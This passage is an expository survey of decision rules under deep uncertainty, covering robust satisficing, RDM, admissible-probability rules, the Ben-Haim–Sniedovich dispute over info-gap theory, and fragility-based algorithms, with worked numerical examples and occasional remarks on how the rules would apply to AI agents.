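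Their argument has four steps. First, most decisions in life involve this kind of uncertainty at least as much as they involve known odds. Second, maximizing expected utility is unreliable in such cases, and may even be self-deceptive, because it uses probabilities that nobody can specify. Third, robust satisficing is a reasonable alternative that does not need those probabilities. Fourth, info-gap theory gives this alternative a mathematical form already used in fields from conservation to structural engineering.

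Schwartz and colleagues present robust satisficing as a normative standard, meaning one that an ideal chooser would follow. Simon's satisficing was only prescriptive, meaning advice for people whose minds are too limited to maximize. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the line between the two can be hard to draw. Robust satisficing is merely prescriptive when the missing information exists but takes too much effort to collect, and normative when no amount of effort would produce it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that can gather and analyse data easily would have fewer occasions for robust satisficing than a person, but would still have some.

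Schwartz and colleagues also give the example of saving for retirement. A saver could look for the investments with the highest expected value, or for those that would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions. These are likely to be very different portfolios, and Schwartz and colleagues think the second aim may be right even for a saver who knows something about the odds. Caring about a target is compatible with maximizing expected utility. A maximizer who gets a utility of 1 from having at least $1 million and 0 from having less will choose the portfolio with the highest probability of reaching it. The robust satisficer differs from this maximizer only in not using probabilities to compare portfolios.

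Robustness also has a more modest use, which is to help people choose among similar options without rejecting expected utility in general. When several colleges are excellent, the uncertainty about each may be larger than the differences between them, so calculating which is best is a waste of effort. But the colleges may still differ in how good they would be if things went wrong, and a student could choose among them on that basis.

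The argument is weakest where it moves from the failure of expected value maximization to the adoption of robust satisficing, because maximin and minimax regret do not need probabilities either. Schwartz and colleagues respond that maximin, which they call minimax, requires the chooser to know the worst outcome, which is sometimes impossible. They add that it insures only against that outcome, whereas a robust satisficer wants an acceptable result across many different developments. But there are other rivals, including rules that use sets of probabilities.

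### Rules for a set of admissible probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the complaint against best guesses also applies to most of these rivals. The liberal rule permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one admissible probability assignment. If the probability of ordinary rainfall can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, the water agent may choose plan A, which is best if the probability is above 7/16, or plan B, which is best if it is below 7/16. This is hardly an improvement on a best guess, since a single assignment can justify an option, however badly that option does under the others. The more permissive maximal rule excludes an option only if some single alternative has higher expected utility under every admissible assignment. It has the same problem because it permits everything the liberal rule permits.

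Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the liberal rule would probably permit all three climate policies that Robalino and Lempert compared. It seems more likely to permit only two, because subsidies alone were never a viable response in the study. Even then, the policymaker would still have to choose between a tax alone and a tax combined with subsidies.

Other rules use only the extremes of each option's expected utility. Maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, as the water agent did earlier. Another rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected utility. Suppose two climate policies have the following invented scores, and the evidence rules out no probability assignment.

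| Policy | No market failures | Moderate failures | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90 | 85 | 20 |
| N | 91 | 22 | 21 |

The lowest possible expected score is 20 for M and 21 for N, and the highest is 90 for M and 91 for N. Both rules therefore rank N above M, whatever weights the Hurwicz rule uses. Yet M is only one point worse at either extreme and 63 points better in between. Mogensen and Thorstad object that these rules give the most extreme probability assignments too much influence.

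The example is a persuasive case for paying attention to the middle of the range, but it does not favour satisficing in particular. A maximizer who gave the three scenarios equal probabilities would also choose M, with an expected score of 65 against about 45.

The complaint also doesn't justify choosing only options that are best under every admissible assignment. This conservative rule would leave the water agent with no permissible plan, because A is best in one part of the range and B in the other. The complaint must instead rest on the idea that a good option does well under *more* of the admissible assignments than its rivals. But it is hard to explain what "more" means here without bringing back the probabilities that the agent was supposed to lack.

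### Does robustness smuggle in probabilities?

Schwartz and colleagues argue that we can judge one option more robust than another without estimating how likely things are to go wrong. In their example, Brown University has three biologists in a student's field and Swarthmore College has one. Brown is more robust because it could lose two of them and still suit the student, while Swarthmore could not lose any.

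But suppose Brown's three biologists share a grant and plan to move together, while Swarthmore's one biologist has just bought a house near the campus. Brown can still withstand more departures, but the student would be unwise to rely on that. The number of departures a college can withstand seems a good guide only if the student assumes something about how likely those departures are.

The problem is easiest to see when an agent counts scenarios. Suppose there are n scenarios and an option reaches the target in k of them. Now give every scenario the same probability, 1/n, and let utility be 1 when the option reaches the target and 0 when it does not. The expected utility is

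k × (1/n) × 1 + (n − k) × (1/n) × 0 = k/n.

Ranking options by k/n is the same as ranking them by k. An agent that counts scenarios therefore makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer with equal probabilities and an all-or-nothing utility function. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who wrote an influential early paper on robustness in 1972, noted this equivalence themselves.

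Equal probabilities can be a poor assumption. Suppose plan E reaches the target only under ordinary rainfall, while plan F reaches it only in a long drought or when the main river is polluted. F wins by two scenarios to one, even if the agent has good evidence that ordinary rainfall is much more likely than the other two together. If the agent then divides ordinary rainfall into years with a wet, average or dry spring, E wins by three to two, although neither the plans nor the climate has changed. Anyone who can add scenarios to the list therefore has some influence over the choice.

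Robalino and Lempert were right not to choose a policy by counting their 1,611 combinations, because the number in any region depended partly on how the search algorithm worked. But they still used equal weights when showing which probabilities favoured each policy. They sorted the possible economies into six grades by the strength of their market failures, varied the probability of one grade, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other five. The point at which one policy overtakes the other depends partly on that division.

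#### Measuring a range of probabilities

An agent that works with admissible probabilities instead of plain scenarios has a similar difficulty. RDM researchers trace their approach to the domain criterion, which Starr proposed in 1966. His rule was to give every possible probability assignment equal weight and choose the option that is best under the largest share of them. Starr thought this more reasonable than relying on a single assignment, because the choice might be too sensitive to it.

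Giving equal weight to every assignment is not fully neutral, because the choice of plan can depend on how the agent describes its uncertainty. In the water example, plan A is best when the probability of ordinary rainfall is between 7/16 and 0.8. This is 72.5% of the admissible range, so the domain criterion selects A. With the same evidence, the agent could instead use the odds against ordinary rainfall, which run from 0.25 to about 2.33. Plan A is best when these odds are below 9/7, or about 1.29, which covers only 49.7% of the range, so the criterion selects B.

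A robust satisficer with a target expected score of 50 chooses B on either scale, because B reaches the target at every admissible probability where A does, and at some where A doesn't. Comparisons of this kind need no weights and are the most secure use of robust satisficing, but many pairs of options can't be compared this way.

#### Savage's objection and a possible reply

Weights on probabilities lead to a deeper problem, which Savage pressed. Suppose the agent thinks there is one correct probability of ordinary rainfall, given its evidence, and that this is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7. Its own probability should then be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. In general, an agent's probability for a hypothesis H should be

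Pr(H) = the sum, over every possible value x, of x × Pr(the correct probability of H is x).

So an agent with precise probabilities about probabilities also has a precise probability for rainfall. The calculation assumes that a rational agent that learned the correct probability would adopt it. Mogensen and Thorstad find this very plausible, though it has critics. If the assumption holds, a robust satisficer that relies on probabilities about probabilities could still decline to maximize expected value, but not on the grounds that it lacks probabilities.

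Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. A probability measure applies to a sample space, a set of possibilities exactly one of which is true, and the set of admissible probabilities need not be like this. The philosopher James Joyce, for example, holds that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, our opinions should be equally imprecise. On his view the correct response to the evidence is the whole set, not any single member of it. The share of the set that favours an option is then not the probability of anything, just as the share of a committee that backs a proposal is not the probability that the proposal is right.

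They say they are interested in this reply but not wholly persuaded. Measuring the set may appeal to people only because they tacitly treat it as a list of candidates for the truth. Anyone who believes that a correct probability exists also cannot use the reply, and many researchers on deep uncertainty seem to believe this, since they describe probabilities as "unknown".

The reply also fails for plain scenarios. Exactly one of them will come about, so they form a sample space, and a measure that gives each the same weight behaves like a uniform probability distribution. This is a serious problem for RDM, since its users more often test plans against possible futures than against sets of probabilities. Users could state their weights openly and test other weights, as Robalino and Lempert partly did. That would be sensible, but it would bring them much closer to Broome's advice to do one's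 best with probabilities.

Schwartz and colleagues would prefer not to count at all. Suppose the best estimate is that the sea will rise by 1 centimetre per decade, and nobody knows how wrong that estimate is. They would measure how large an error each policy could tolerate, without assuming that any probability distribution exists. Info-gap theory takes this approach, and it has its own critics.

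### Why settle for good enough?

Being able to measure robustness does not show that an agent should satisfice. Starr's criterion rewards options for being *best* under many probability assignments, so it is a rule of robust optimizing. Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing against it by comparing probability assignments to voters. Under Starr's criterion, each assignment casts one vote for the option that is best under it, as in a plurality election. Robust satisficing instead lets each assignment vote for every option that reaches the target, as in approval voting, where people may vote for as many candidates as they find acceptable.

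In plurality elections, similar options can split the vote. If 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But suppose the ballot instead offers two versions of the combined policy, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly between them. Each version gets 30% of the vote, so the tax wins with 40%, although most voters still prefer either version to it. Under approval voting, most people who approve of one version would presumably approve of the other, and the tax would not win.

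The same thing can happen to the water agent. Suppose it replaces plan A with three slightly different reservoir sizes, which split the range where A was best about equally. Each is then best in about 24% of the admissible range, so plan B wins under Starr's criterion with 27.5%. Any plan can be subdivided in many ways, so the choice would depend on how finely the agent happened to describe its options. This would be a particular problem for an AI agent that generates its own list of plans, though neither Starr nor Mogensen and Thorstad discuss such agents.

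This is a strong argument against the domain criterion, but not against maximizing expected utility, because a maximizer scores each option separately and so also avoids the problem. Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that approval voting may be no better than voting methods that need no threshold. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to combining robustness with satisficing.

A threshold also discards information about how far each outcome falls above or below it. Suppose an agent has a target of 50 and ten scenarios. A plan that scores 51 in all ten is more robust than one that scores 100 in nine and 49 in the tenth. The agent may be right to prefer the first plan if people die of thirst below 50, but the preference makes little sense if 50 is just a convenient round number. The case for satisficing is therefore strongest where something important changes at the target.

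### Fixed and relative targets

RDM analysts often define "good enough" as having small regret. This brings back a form of the vote-splitting problem, because adding an option can change the agent's choice even if the agent rejects the new option, as happened with minimax regret. Suppose an option is good enough in a scenario if its regret there is at most 20, and the agent chooses the option that is good enough in the most scenarios. The scores are again invented.

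| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| H | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| J | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only G and H are available, G is good enough in four scenarios and H in three, so the agent chooses G. When J becomes available, G's regret in scenarios 1 and 2 rises from 0 to 40. G and J are then each good enough in only two scenarios, while H is still good enough in three, so the agent switches to H.

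With a fixed target of 50, G reaches the target in four scenarios whether or not J is on the list, so the agent keeps choosing G. This satisfies a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called alpha, which requires that an option chosen from a long list also be chosen from any shorter list that includes it. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed target over one based on regret.

Lempert and colleagues use regret because decision-makers want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". This concern is understandable in a politician who will have to defend the decision, but it is less clear why an AI agent should share it, unless its designers want its choices to be easy to defend. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding arbitrary switches matters much more.

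They add that regret is a poor way to define a catastrophe. Suppose runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it. Every policy might then have little or no regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Judged against a fixed target, every policy would correctly count as a failure.

A fixed target has the opposite weakness, because it cannot rank the options when all of them miss it in every scenario or all of them meet it in every scenario. In these cases the agent needs another rule, such as choosing the option with the highest expected score on its best guess. Regret always allows some comparison, which may be part of its appeal to analysts who do not know in advance what performance is achievable.

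### Evidence from practice

Arguments about voting and sample spaces would matter less if robust satisficing had a record of producing good results. Lempert and colleagues have said that the benefits of RDM must ultimately be tested empirically. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is meant for policies whose effects unfold over many decades, and the method is only a few decades old. The evidence that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty does not show that RDM does better than other alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robust satisficing in long-term policy must rest mainly on its intuitive appeal as a principle, although they leave room for indirect evidence.

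Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and great uncertainty. Some used a tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and others used one that presented it as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

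This shows that presentation affects choice, but not that the robust strategies were better. Also, focusing on the worst futures is closer to maximin than to robust satisficing.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied the part of RDM in which algorithms identify the conditions that make a plan fail. They ran two experiments and interviewed experts. The experts found scenarios written by people easier to understand and more useful for defining a problem. They thought the computer-generated ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices. These are opinions about usefulness, and nobody tracked how the resulting decisions turned out.

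Use of the methods outside research is still limited. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) catalogued 28 resources and 16 software tools in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*. They attributed the slow uptake partly to scattered guidance and found that the tools remain difficult to apply to large problems. In *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021) report criticism that the methods do not fully reflect the circumstances in which people make decisions.

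Researchers could run AI agents through thousands of simulated problems and compare the results of different decision rules, but whoever built the simulation would have to decide how often each scenario occurred. The test would then measure how well each rule performed under that probability distribution, and a maximizer that knew the distribution would have the highest average score by definition. A more informative test would hide the distribution from the agents and vary it widely, although the researchers would still have to choose which distributions to include.

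## Info-gap theory and the dispute over it

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for people who have a best estimate but don't know how wrong it could be. They choose the option that would still reach their target under the largest error in the estimate. This seems to let a robust satisficer compare options without counting scenarios or weighting probabilities.

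Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued since 2006 that info-gap theory is neither new nor suitable for severe uncertainty. He calls it a "voodoo" theory, and Ben-Haim calls his criticism "tendentious". The dispute matters to designers of AI agents because an agent also has to start from a model of the world that may be badly wrong.

### Robustness and opportuneness

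Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, describes the uncertainty with a family of nested sets. Let u be the uncertain quantity. For each number h, the set contains every value of u that lies within h of the best estimate. When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate, and as h grows, the set takes in more values without losing any. The robustness of an option d is then

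the largest h such that d reaches the target at every value of u within h of the estimate.

Suppose u is next season's rainfall in some unit, the best estimate is 5, and the target is a payoff of 8. Decision 1 has a payoff of 20 − 4|u − 5|, which is 20 if the estimate is right but falls by 4 for each unit of error. Decision 2 has a payoff of 12 − |u − 5|. Decision 1 reaches the target when the error is at most 3, and decision 2 when it is at most 4. Their robustness is therefore 3 and 4, and the agent chooses decision 2.

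The ranking depends on the target:

| Target | Robustness of decision 1 | Robustness of decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | misses the target even at the estimate |

In general, the robustness is (20 − target)/4 for decision 1 and 12 − target for decision 2. These are equal when the target is 28/3, or about 9.3, and decision 1 is more robust for higher targets.

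The table also illustrates Ben-Haim's main objection to choosing the option with the highest payoff on the best estimate. Decision 1 has a predicted payoff of 20, but its robustness at a target of 20 is zero because any error could make it fall short. The objection is fair against an agent that treats its estimate as certain. It is weaker against an expected utility maximizer, which averages over the possible errors, though Ben-Haim would answer that the probabilities in that average may be wrong too.

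Errors can also turn out well, so Ben-Haim adds a second measure, opportuneness. It is the smallest h at which some value of u would produce a windfall, a result much better than expected, so lower values are better. Suppose a steep option pays 2u and a gentle option pays u + 5. Both pay 10 at the estimate, u = 5. If the target is 8 and a payoff of 16 counts as a windfall, the steep option has a robustness of 1 and the gentle one a robustness of 2. But the steep option could produce the windfall after an error of 3, while the gentle option would need an error of 6. The steep option is therefore more opportune and less robust. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options, or giving up a little robustness for a much better chance of exploiting a surprise.

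### Is info-gap a form of maximin?

Ben-Haim's 2006 book presents info-gap as "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich (2007) proved in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that info-gap is an instance of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald had applied to uncertainty in 1945. In Wald's model, the agent moves first, and then an imaginary opponent called Nature picks the state that is worst for the agent.

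For the translation, the agent chooses both an option d and a distance h. Nature then chooses any value of u within h of the estimate. The agent scores h if the option reaches the target at that value and 0 if it does not. A maximin agent looks for

the maximum, over all d and h, of the minimum score that Nature can impose.

In the rainfall example with a target of 8, an agent that chooses decision 2 and h = 4 is sure to score 4, because the worst payoff within that distance is exactly 8. If it chooses h = 5, Nature can pick a rainfall of 0 or 10, which lowers the payoff to 7 and the score to 0. With decision 1, the highest score the agent can guarantee is 3, from h = 3. So the maximin agent chooses decision 2 with h = 4, which is also the info-gap answer. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, gives a shorter version of the proof in which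 missing the target scores minus infinity.

Ben-Haim (2010) replied, in a set of answers to frequently asked questions, that robust satisficing and maximin are different strategies because they do not always lead to the same choice. Suppose the agent believes its rainfall estimate is off by at most 4, and it needs a payoff of 10. The worst payoffs within that distance are 4 for decision 1 and 8 for decision 2, so ordinary maximin selects decision 2. But decision 1 yields at least 10 for errors of up to 2.5, while decision 2 does so only for errors of up to 2, so a robust satisficer selects decision 1.

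He accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer's choice as maximin by attributing to the agent a suitable belief about the largest possible error. But the agent cannot adjust its own beliefs to make the description fit. He adds that info-gap does not require a known worst case, which helps when nobody can distinguish extreme possibilities from impossibilities.

Both men are right, because they describe different games. In Sniedovich's game, Nature minimizes a score built from h, while in the one Ben-Haim uses for comparison, Nature minimizes the payoff itself within a fixed distance. The proof refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new, but it does not show that info-gap is a bad rule, and Sniedovich himself says that the flaw does not lie in using maximin. Translating info-gap into maximin also has a practical benefit, since programmers can often calculate robustness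 with existing maximin algorithms, as Ben-Haim agrees.

The practical difference is that ordinary maximin requires the designer to supply a limit on how wrong the estimate can be, while info-gap requires a target. A water company, for example, may well know how much water its customers need but not how far off its rainfall forecast could be.

### The radius of stability

Sniedovich (2010) also argues in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that info-gap robustness is a new name for an older idea, the radius of stability. This is the radius of the largest ball around a system's normal operating values within which the system stays stable. In Sniedovich's argument, the two quantities are the same if "stable" means "reaches the target".

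Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, traces the term to a 1957 paper by von Hoerner, who used it for the limit beyond which external forces sweep stars away. Milner and Reynolds applied it to numerical formulas in 1962, and control engineers have long used a similar measure for the disturbances a system can withstand. For someone building an agent, these earlier uses matter more than Ben-Haim's originality, because they were meant for small disturbances to a system whose normal state was a sensible place to start. In *Review 3-2022* (2022), Sniedovich calls such models very useful for local analysis. He objects to using them when the starting point may be little better than a guess.

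### Searching only around the estimate

The most serious objection is that info-gap theory can favor a decision that reaches the target over much less of the possible range. Suppose rainfall is estimated at 5 but could be anything from 0 to 100. Decision 3 reaches the target on 99% of that range, failing only between 6 and 7. Its robustness is 1, because an error just above 1 can make it fail. Decision 2 reaches the target only between 1 and 9, which is 8% of the range, but its robustness is 4, so an info-gap agent prefers it.

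Sniedovich proved that, in general, enlarging the range of possibilities has no effect on robustness once the range extends past the point where the best option first fails. If rainfall could only be between 0 and 10, decision 2 would reach its target on 80% of the range instead of 8%, but its robustness would still be 4. An agent would therefore get the same answer whether it knew a great deal about rainfall or almost nothing.

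The info-gap solution can also change a lot with the estimate. In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the info-gap solution puts 60% of the money into the first asset, with a robustness of about 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the solution is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. An investor with no good reason to prefer one pair of estimates therefore has no basis for choosing between the two portfolios.

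Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, brought the argument to the journal *Risk Analysis*, and Ben-Haim replied in the same issue. Ben-Haim said that starting from a model does not make the analysis local, because the sets keep expanding until the option fails. In his view, the analyst can be confident over a wide range of possibilities if the option tolerates huge errors, but only near the estimate if it tolerates only small ones. The analyst should take a small tolerance as a warning, he said.

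This works well when the robustness is large. An option that reached the target for any rainfall within 90 of the estimate would be safe however poor the estimate was. The approach works badly when every option has low robustness, as in the example. Ben-Haim's reply would discourage confidence in both decision 2 and decision 3, but the rule still ranks decision 2 first. The analyst also has to judge how much robustness is enough, which is hard without some idea of how wrong the estimate is likely to be, and the theory assumes the analyst doesn't know that.

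Some users of info-gap have tried to solve this problem. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes a 2009 paper by Hall and Harvey that assumes values become increasingly unlikely the further they are from the estimate. This gives the agent a reason to care more about nearby values, but Ben-Haim insists that info-gap models contain no information about likelihood. The assumption also doesn't guarantee the right choice. Suppose the agent thinks rainfall is probably between 1 and 9, with every value in that range equally likely, but that otherwise it could be anything from 0 to 100, again with every value equally likely. Decision 2 is then more likely to succeed than decision 3 only if the agent is at least 88% confident in the narrower range.

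Sniedovich's alternative is to examine the whole range of possibilities, or a representative sample of it. But the figure of 99% for decision 3 depends on giving equal weight to equal stretches of rainfall, the same hidden assumption that was a problem for counting scenarios. If the evidence strongly favoured rainfall between 6 and 7, decision 3 would be a terrible choice. The objection therefore shows that info-gap robustness is a poor guide when the estimate is poor, but not that a global count is a good one.

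### When greater robustness means a higher chance of success

Ben-Haim also defends info-gap theory by pointing out that in some problems the more robust option is the one more likely to reach the target, so the agent can choose it without knowing the probabilities. He calls this the proxy property, because robustness stands in for probability.

His simplest case is a choice between an existing technology with known results and a promising new one with uncertain results. If the existing technology reaches the target, keeping it is certain to succeed. If it does not, keeping it is certain to fail, so switching cannot be worse. Either way, the agent can identify an option at least as likely to succeed as the other.

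The property also holds between decisions 1 and 2. With a target of 8, decision 1 succeeds when rainfall is between 2 and 8, and decision 2 succeeds when rainfall is between 1 and 9. Decision 2 succeeds whenever decision 1 does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution.

Ben-Haim proves a more general theorem with two main conditions. First, performance must consistently improve or consistently worsen as a single uncertain number increases, which in the example is the distance between the actual rainfall and the estimate. The second condition, which he calls coherence, matters when the agent's choice affects the probabilities. Roughly, the nested sets must change with the choice in a way that matches the change in probabilities.

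One special case shows how much the agent may need to know. Suppose investment A has an average return of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, investment B has an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target is 7. If the agent measures errors in standard deviations, A has a robustness of (10 − 7)/4 = 0.75 and B has a robustness of (8 − 7)/1 = 1. If both returns are normally distributed, A has about a 77% chance of reaching the target and B about an 84% chance. The ranking would be the same for many other distributions, as long as both returns had the same shape. The agent therefore does not need to know the exact shape, but it still needs the averages and standard deviations, which it may not have under deep uncertainty.

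Ben-Haim acknowledges the theorem's limits in an appendix, where he explains that greater robustness does not generally imply a higher chance of success, because each option may succeed where the other fails. This happens with decisions 2 and 3, since decision 2 succeeds and decision 3 fails at a rainfall of 6.5, while the reverse is true at 50. Which of them is more likely to succeed depends on the probabilities of different amounts of rainfall.

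A further question is how an agent could know that its nested sets are coherent with probabilities it does not know. Ben-Haim answers that competition and trial and error would favour agents whose sets happen to be coherent, and he points to evidence that foraging animals and investors behave like robust satisficers. An AI agent might acquire suitable sets in training in a similar way, though this extrapolates from his argument. This process would be little help in a situation unlike anything in training, or where the first mistake was catastrophic.

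### Rhinos, climate policy and other applications

The philosopher Jan Sprenger takes a position between the two sides. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, discusses how scientists in 1987 compared ways to save the Sumatran rhino, including moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. They recommended captive breeding because it had the highest expected utility. Carrying out the policy had "disastrous consequences", and Sprenger notes that captive populations are especially vulnerable to demographic accidents.

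In 2005, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues reanalysed the problem using a simplified table of probabilities and utilities, which gave captive breeding an expected utility of about 0.16, against 0.09 for each of the other options. When they allowed for errors in these figures, captive breeding remained the best option only if the errors were small. With larger errors, a new reserve was the more robust choice.

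Sprenger considers this an improvement on naive expected utility maximization, because the analyst can start from the best available model and see how quickly its advice breaks down. But a careful maximizer could run a similar check. If the other hazards in the simplified table keep their relative probabilities, the probability of demographic accidents would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.85 before a reserve had the higher expected utility. Only a large error in this one probability would change the advice, so the info-gap result depends on allowing several figures to be wrong at once.

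Sprenger agrees with Sniedovich that the method is local and clearly inadequate if the initial estimate is grossly mistaken. He recommends different kinds of robustness for different problems. When only one model is reasonable but its numbers are doubtful, an analyst can test how far the numbers could move. When several models compete, as in climate science, the analyst should look for conclusions that structurally different models share.

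Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied info-gap and RDM to the same problem. They compared greenhouse gas emissions paths when the climate might respond abruptly after crossing an unknown threshold, and when policymakers could learn about the threshold over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in how they order the analysis, treat gains and losses, and handle imprecise probabilities.

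The study tested four strategies on 2,662 combinations of parameters in a model that included an abrupt collapse of North Atlantic ocean circulation. Sniedovich reviewed a draft and pointed out that the researchers could have tested every strategy on every combination instead of searching outwards from an estimate. This is a good point, since that would produce only 10,648 results. He also complained that he could not check the findings because the draft did not specify how the strategies were scored.

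The similar recommendations suggest that the choice between info-gap and RDM does not always matter much, though one study cannot show how often. The methods have different weaknesses. RDM users consider the whole range of scenarios, but may have to decide how much weight to give each part. Info-gap users avoid that decision by relying heavily on one estimate.

Info-gap users still have to decide how to measure errors. Suppose the rainfall estimate is 5, one plan fails if rainfall drops below 3, and another fails if it rises above 7.5. If errors are measured as differences, the second plan is more robust, because it tolerates an error of 2.5 and the first tolerates only 2. But if errors are measured as ratios, the first is more robust, because it tolerates a factor of about 1.67 and the second only 1.5. Hayes and colleagues, in a 2013 review of ecological applications, list arbitrary choices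 of this kind among four concerns about info-gap. The others are its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local character and the ad hoc way users bring in plausibility. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes their advice not to use info-gap as the default method for severe uncertainty.

Info-gap therefore seems most useful for testing how much error a plan can withstand, when the estimate has some support and the analyst can choose a natural scale for errors. It can also justify choosing an option that succeeds in every case where another does, or one whose robustness is large compared with any plausible error. It is not a reliable way to choose between options that would all fail if a doubtful estimate were slightly wrong.

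### An AI agent with a bad world model

None of these writers discusses AI agents, so applying their dispute to such agents is an extrapolation. One of Ben-Haim's arguments gives a reason to expect that AI agents will often have bad models. People and organizations change their behaviour when they discover something, and nobody can predict what they will discover, so any model based on their past behaviour is liable to fail. An agent that works among people, companies and other AI systems would face this problem constantly.

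A human analyst who finds that the best plan has a robustness of 4 on a range of 100 can stop and look for better information, but an agent that only maximizes robustness will carry out the plan. Its designers could instead require a minimum level of robustness, below which the agent must gather more evidence or ask a person. They could base the minimum on the agent's record. If its rainfall forecasts have rarely been wrong by more than 3, a robustness of 4 is reassuring. But that record is also evidence about the probabilities, which an expected utility maximizer could use.

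Sprenger's advice about competing models also applies here. Suppose a second credible model estimates rainfall at 60 instead of 5. Decision 2 would then yield −43, far below the target, while decision 3 would reach the target and have a robustness of 53. The agent would see that its preference for decision 2 depended entirely on the first model. For this check to be useful, the agent needs models with different basic assumptions, because models trained on the same data may share the same mistake.

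Because the search is local, remote possibilities also do not influence the choice, which may be an advantage when the possibility is a stranger's incredible claim. But expanding the nested sets does not help with possibilities the agent has never thought of, such as the power cut in the water example.

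## Algorithms that aim for a target

Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, have formulated robust satisficing as problems a computer can solve. Unlike info-gap theory, their algorithms measure how badly a plan misses its target as the facts differ more from the estimate. An artificial agent could run these algorithms, but most published tests concern stock control, investment and similar problems.

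### The optimizer's curse

Part of the motivation for these algorithms is the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler's 2006 name for the fact that the option that looks best is probably overrated. Suppose an agent picks the plan with the highest estimated value from three plans that are all worth 50. Each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the others. At least one estimate is too high in seven cases out of eight, so the highest estimate averages 7/8 × 60 + 1/8 × 40 = 57.5, which is 7.5 more than the agent gets. With ten plans, the highest estimate would average almost 60, and the agent would still get 50.

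Picking the plan with the highest estimate introduces a bias, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. The bias grows with the number of plans, which is a problem for an AI agent that can generate thousands. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2022) shows that the same thing happens with data. If an agent picks the option with the lowest average cost in a sample, that average tends to understate the option's true cost.

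A careful expected utility maximizer can avoid the optimizer's curse. If it knows that such plans are usually worth about 50 and that its estimates are noisy, it will lower an estimate of 60 toward 50 before comparing plans. But to do this it needs to know how much the plans vary in value and how noisy its estimates are, and under deep uncertainty it may know neither.

### Minimizing fragility

Long and colleagues start with a reference distribution, usually the frequencies in past data. The designer sets a target, and the agent looks for the option whose results fall short of it most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the reference. They write this in terms of costs. In terms of scores, the fragility of an option is

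the smallest k ≥ 0 such that, for every distribution P, the expected score under P is at least target − k × (distance from P to the reference).

The agent chooses the option with the lowest fragility. In the water plans example, the reference is the original best guesses (0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1), and the distance is the share of probability that has to move from one scenario to another. Long and colleagues mostly use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the scenarios are.

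For plan A and a target of 50, the worst change moves the whole 0.7 from ordinary rainfall to a polluted river, which lowers A's expected score from 75 to 12. That is 38 below the target, so A's fragility is 38/0.7, or about 54.3. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Target | Fragility of A | Fragility of B | Fragility of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 38.9 | 0 | C |
| 50 | 54.3 | 50 | infinite | B |
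| 60 | 68.6 | 63.6 | infinite | B |
| 70 | 82.9 | infinite | infinite | A |
| 80 | infinite | infinite | infinite | none |

A plan's fragility guarantees a minimum expected score for any distance between the true distribution and the reference. If the distance is 0.2, plan B's expected score is at least 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 40. However, the agent still doesn't know the actual distance.

Info-gap robustness with the same distance would favour A at a target of 50, because A reaches the target until about 28% of the probability has moved, and B only until about 17% has. Fragility favours B because it also counts distributions much further from the starting one, in which ordinary rainfall never occurs. It therefore takes account of what happens beyond the first failure, which info-gap ignores, but a distribution that the agent considers absurd can determine the choice.

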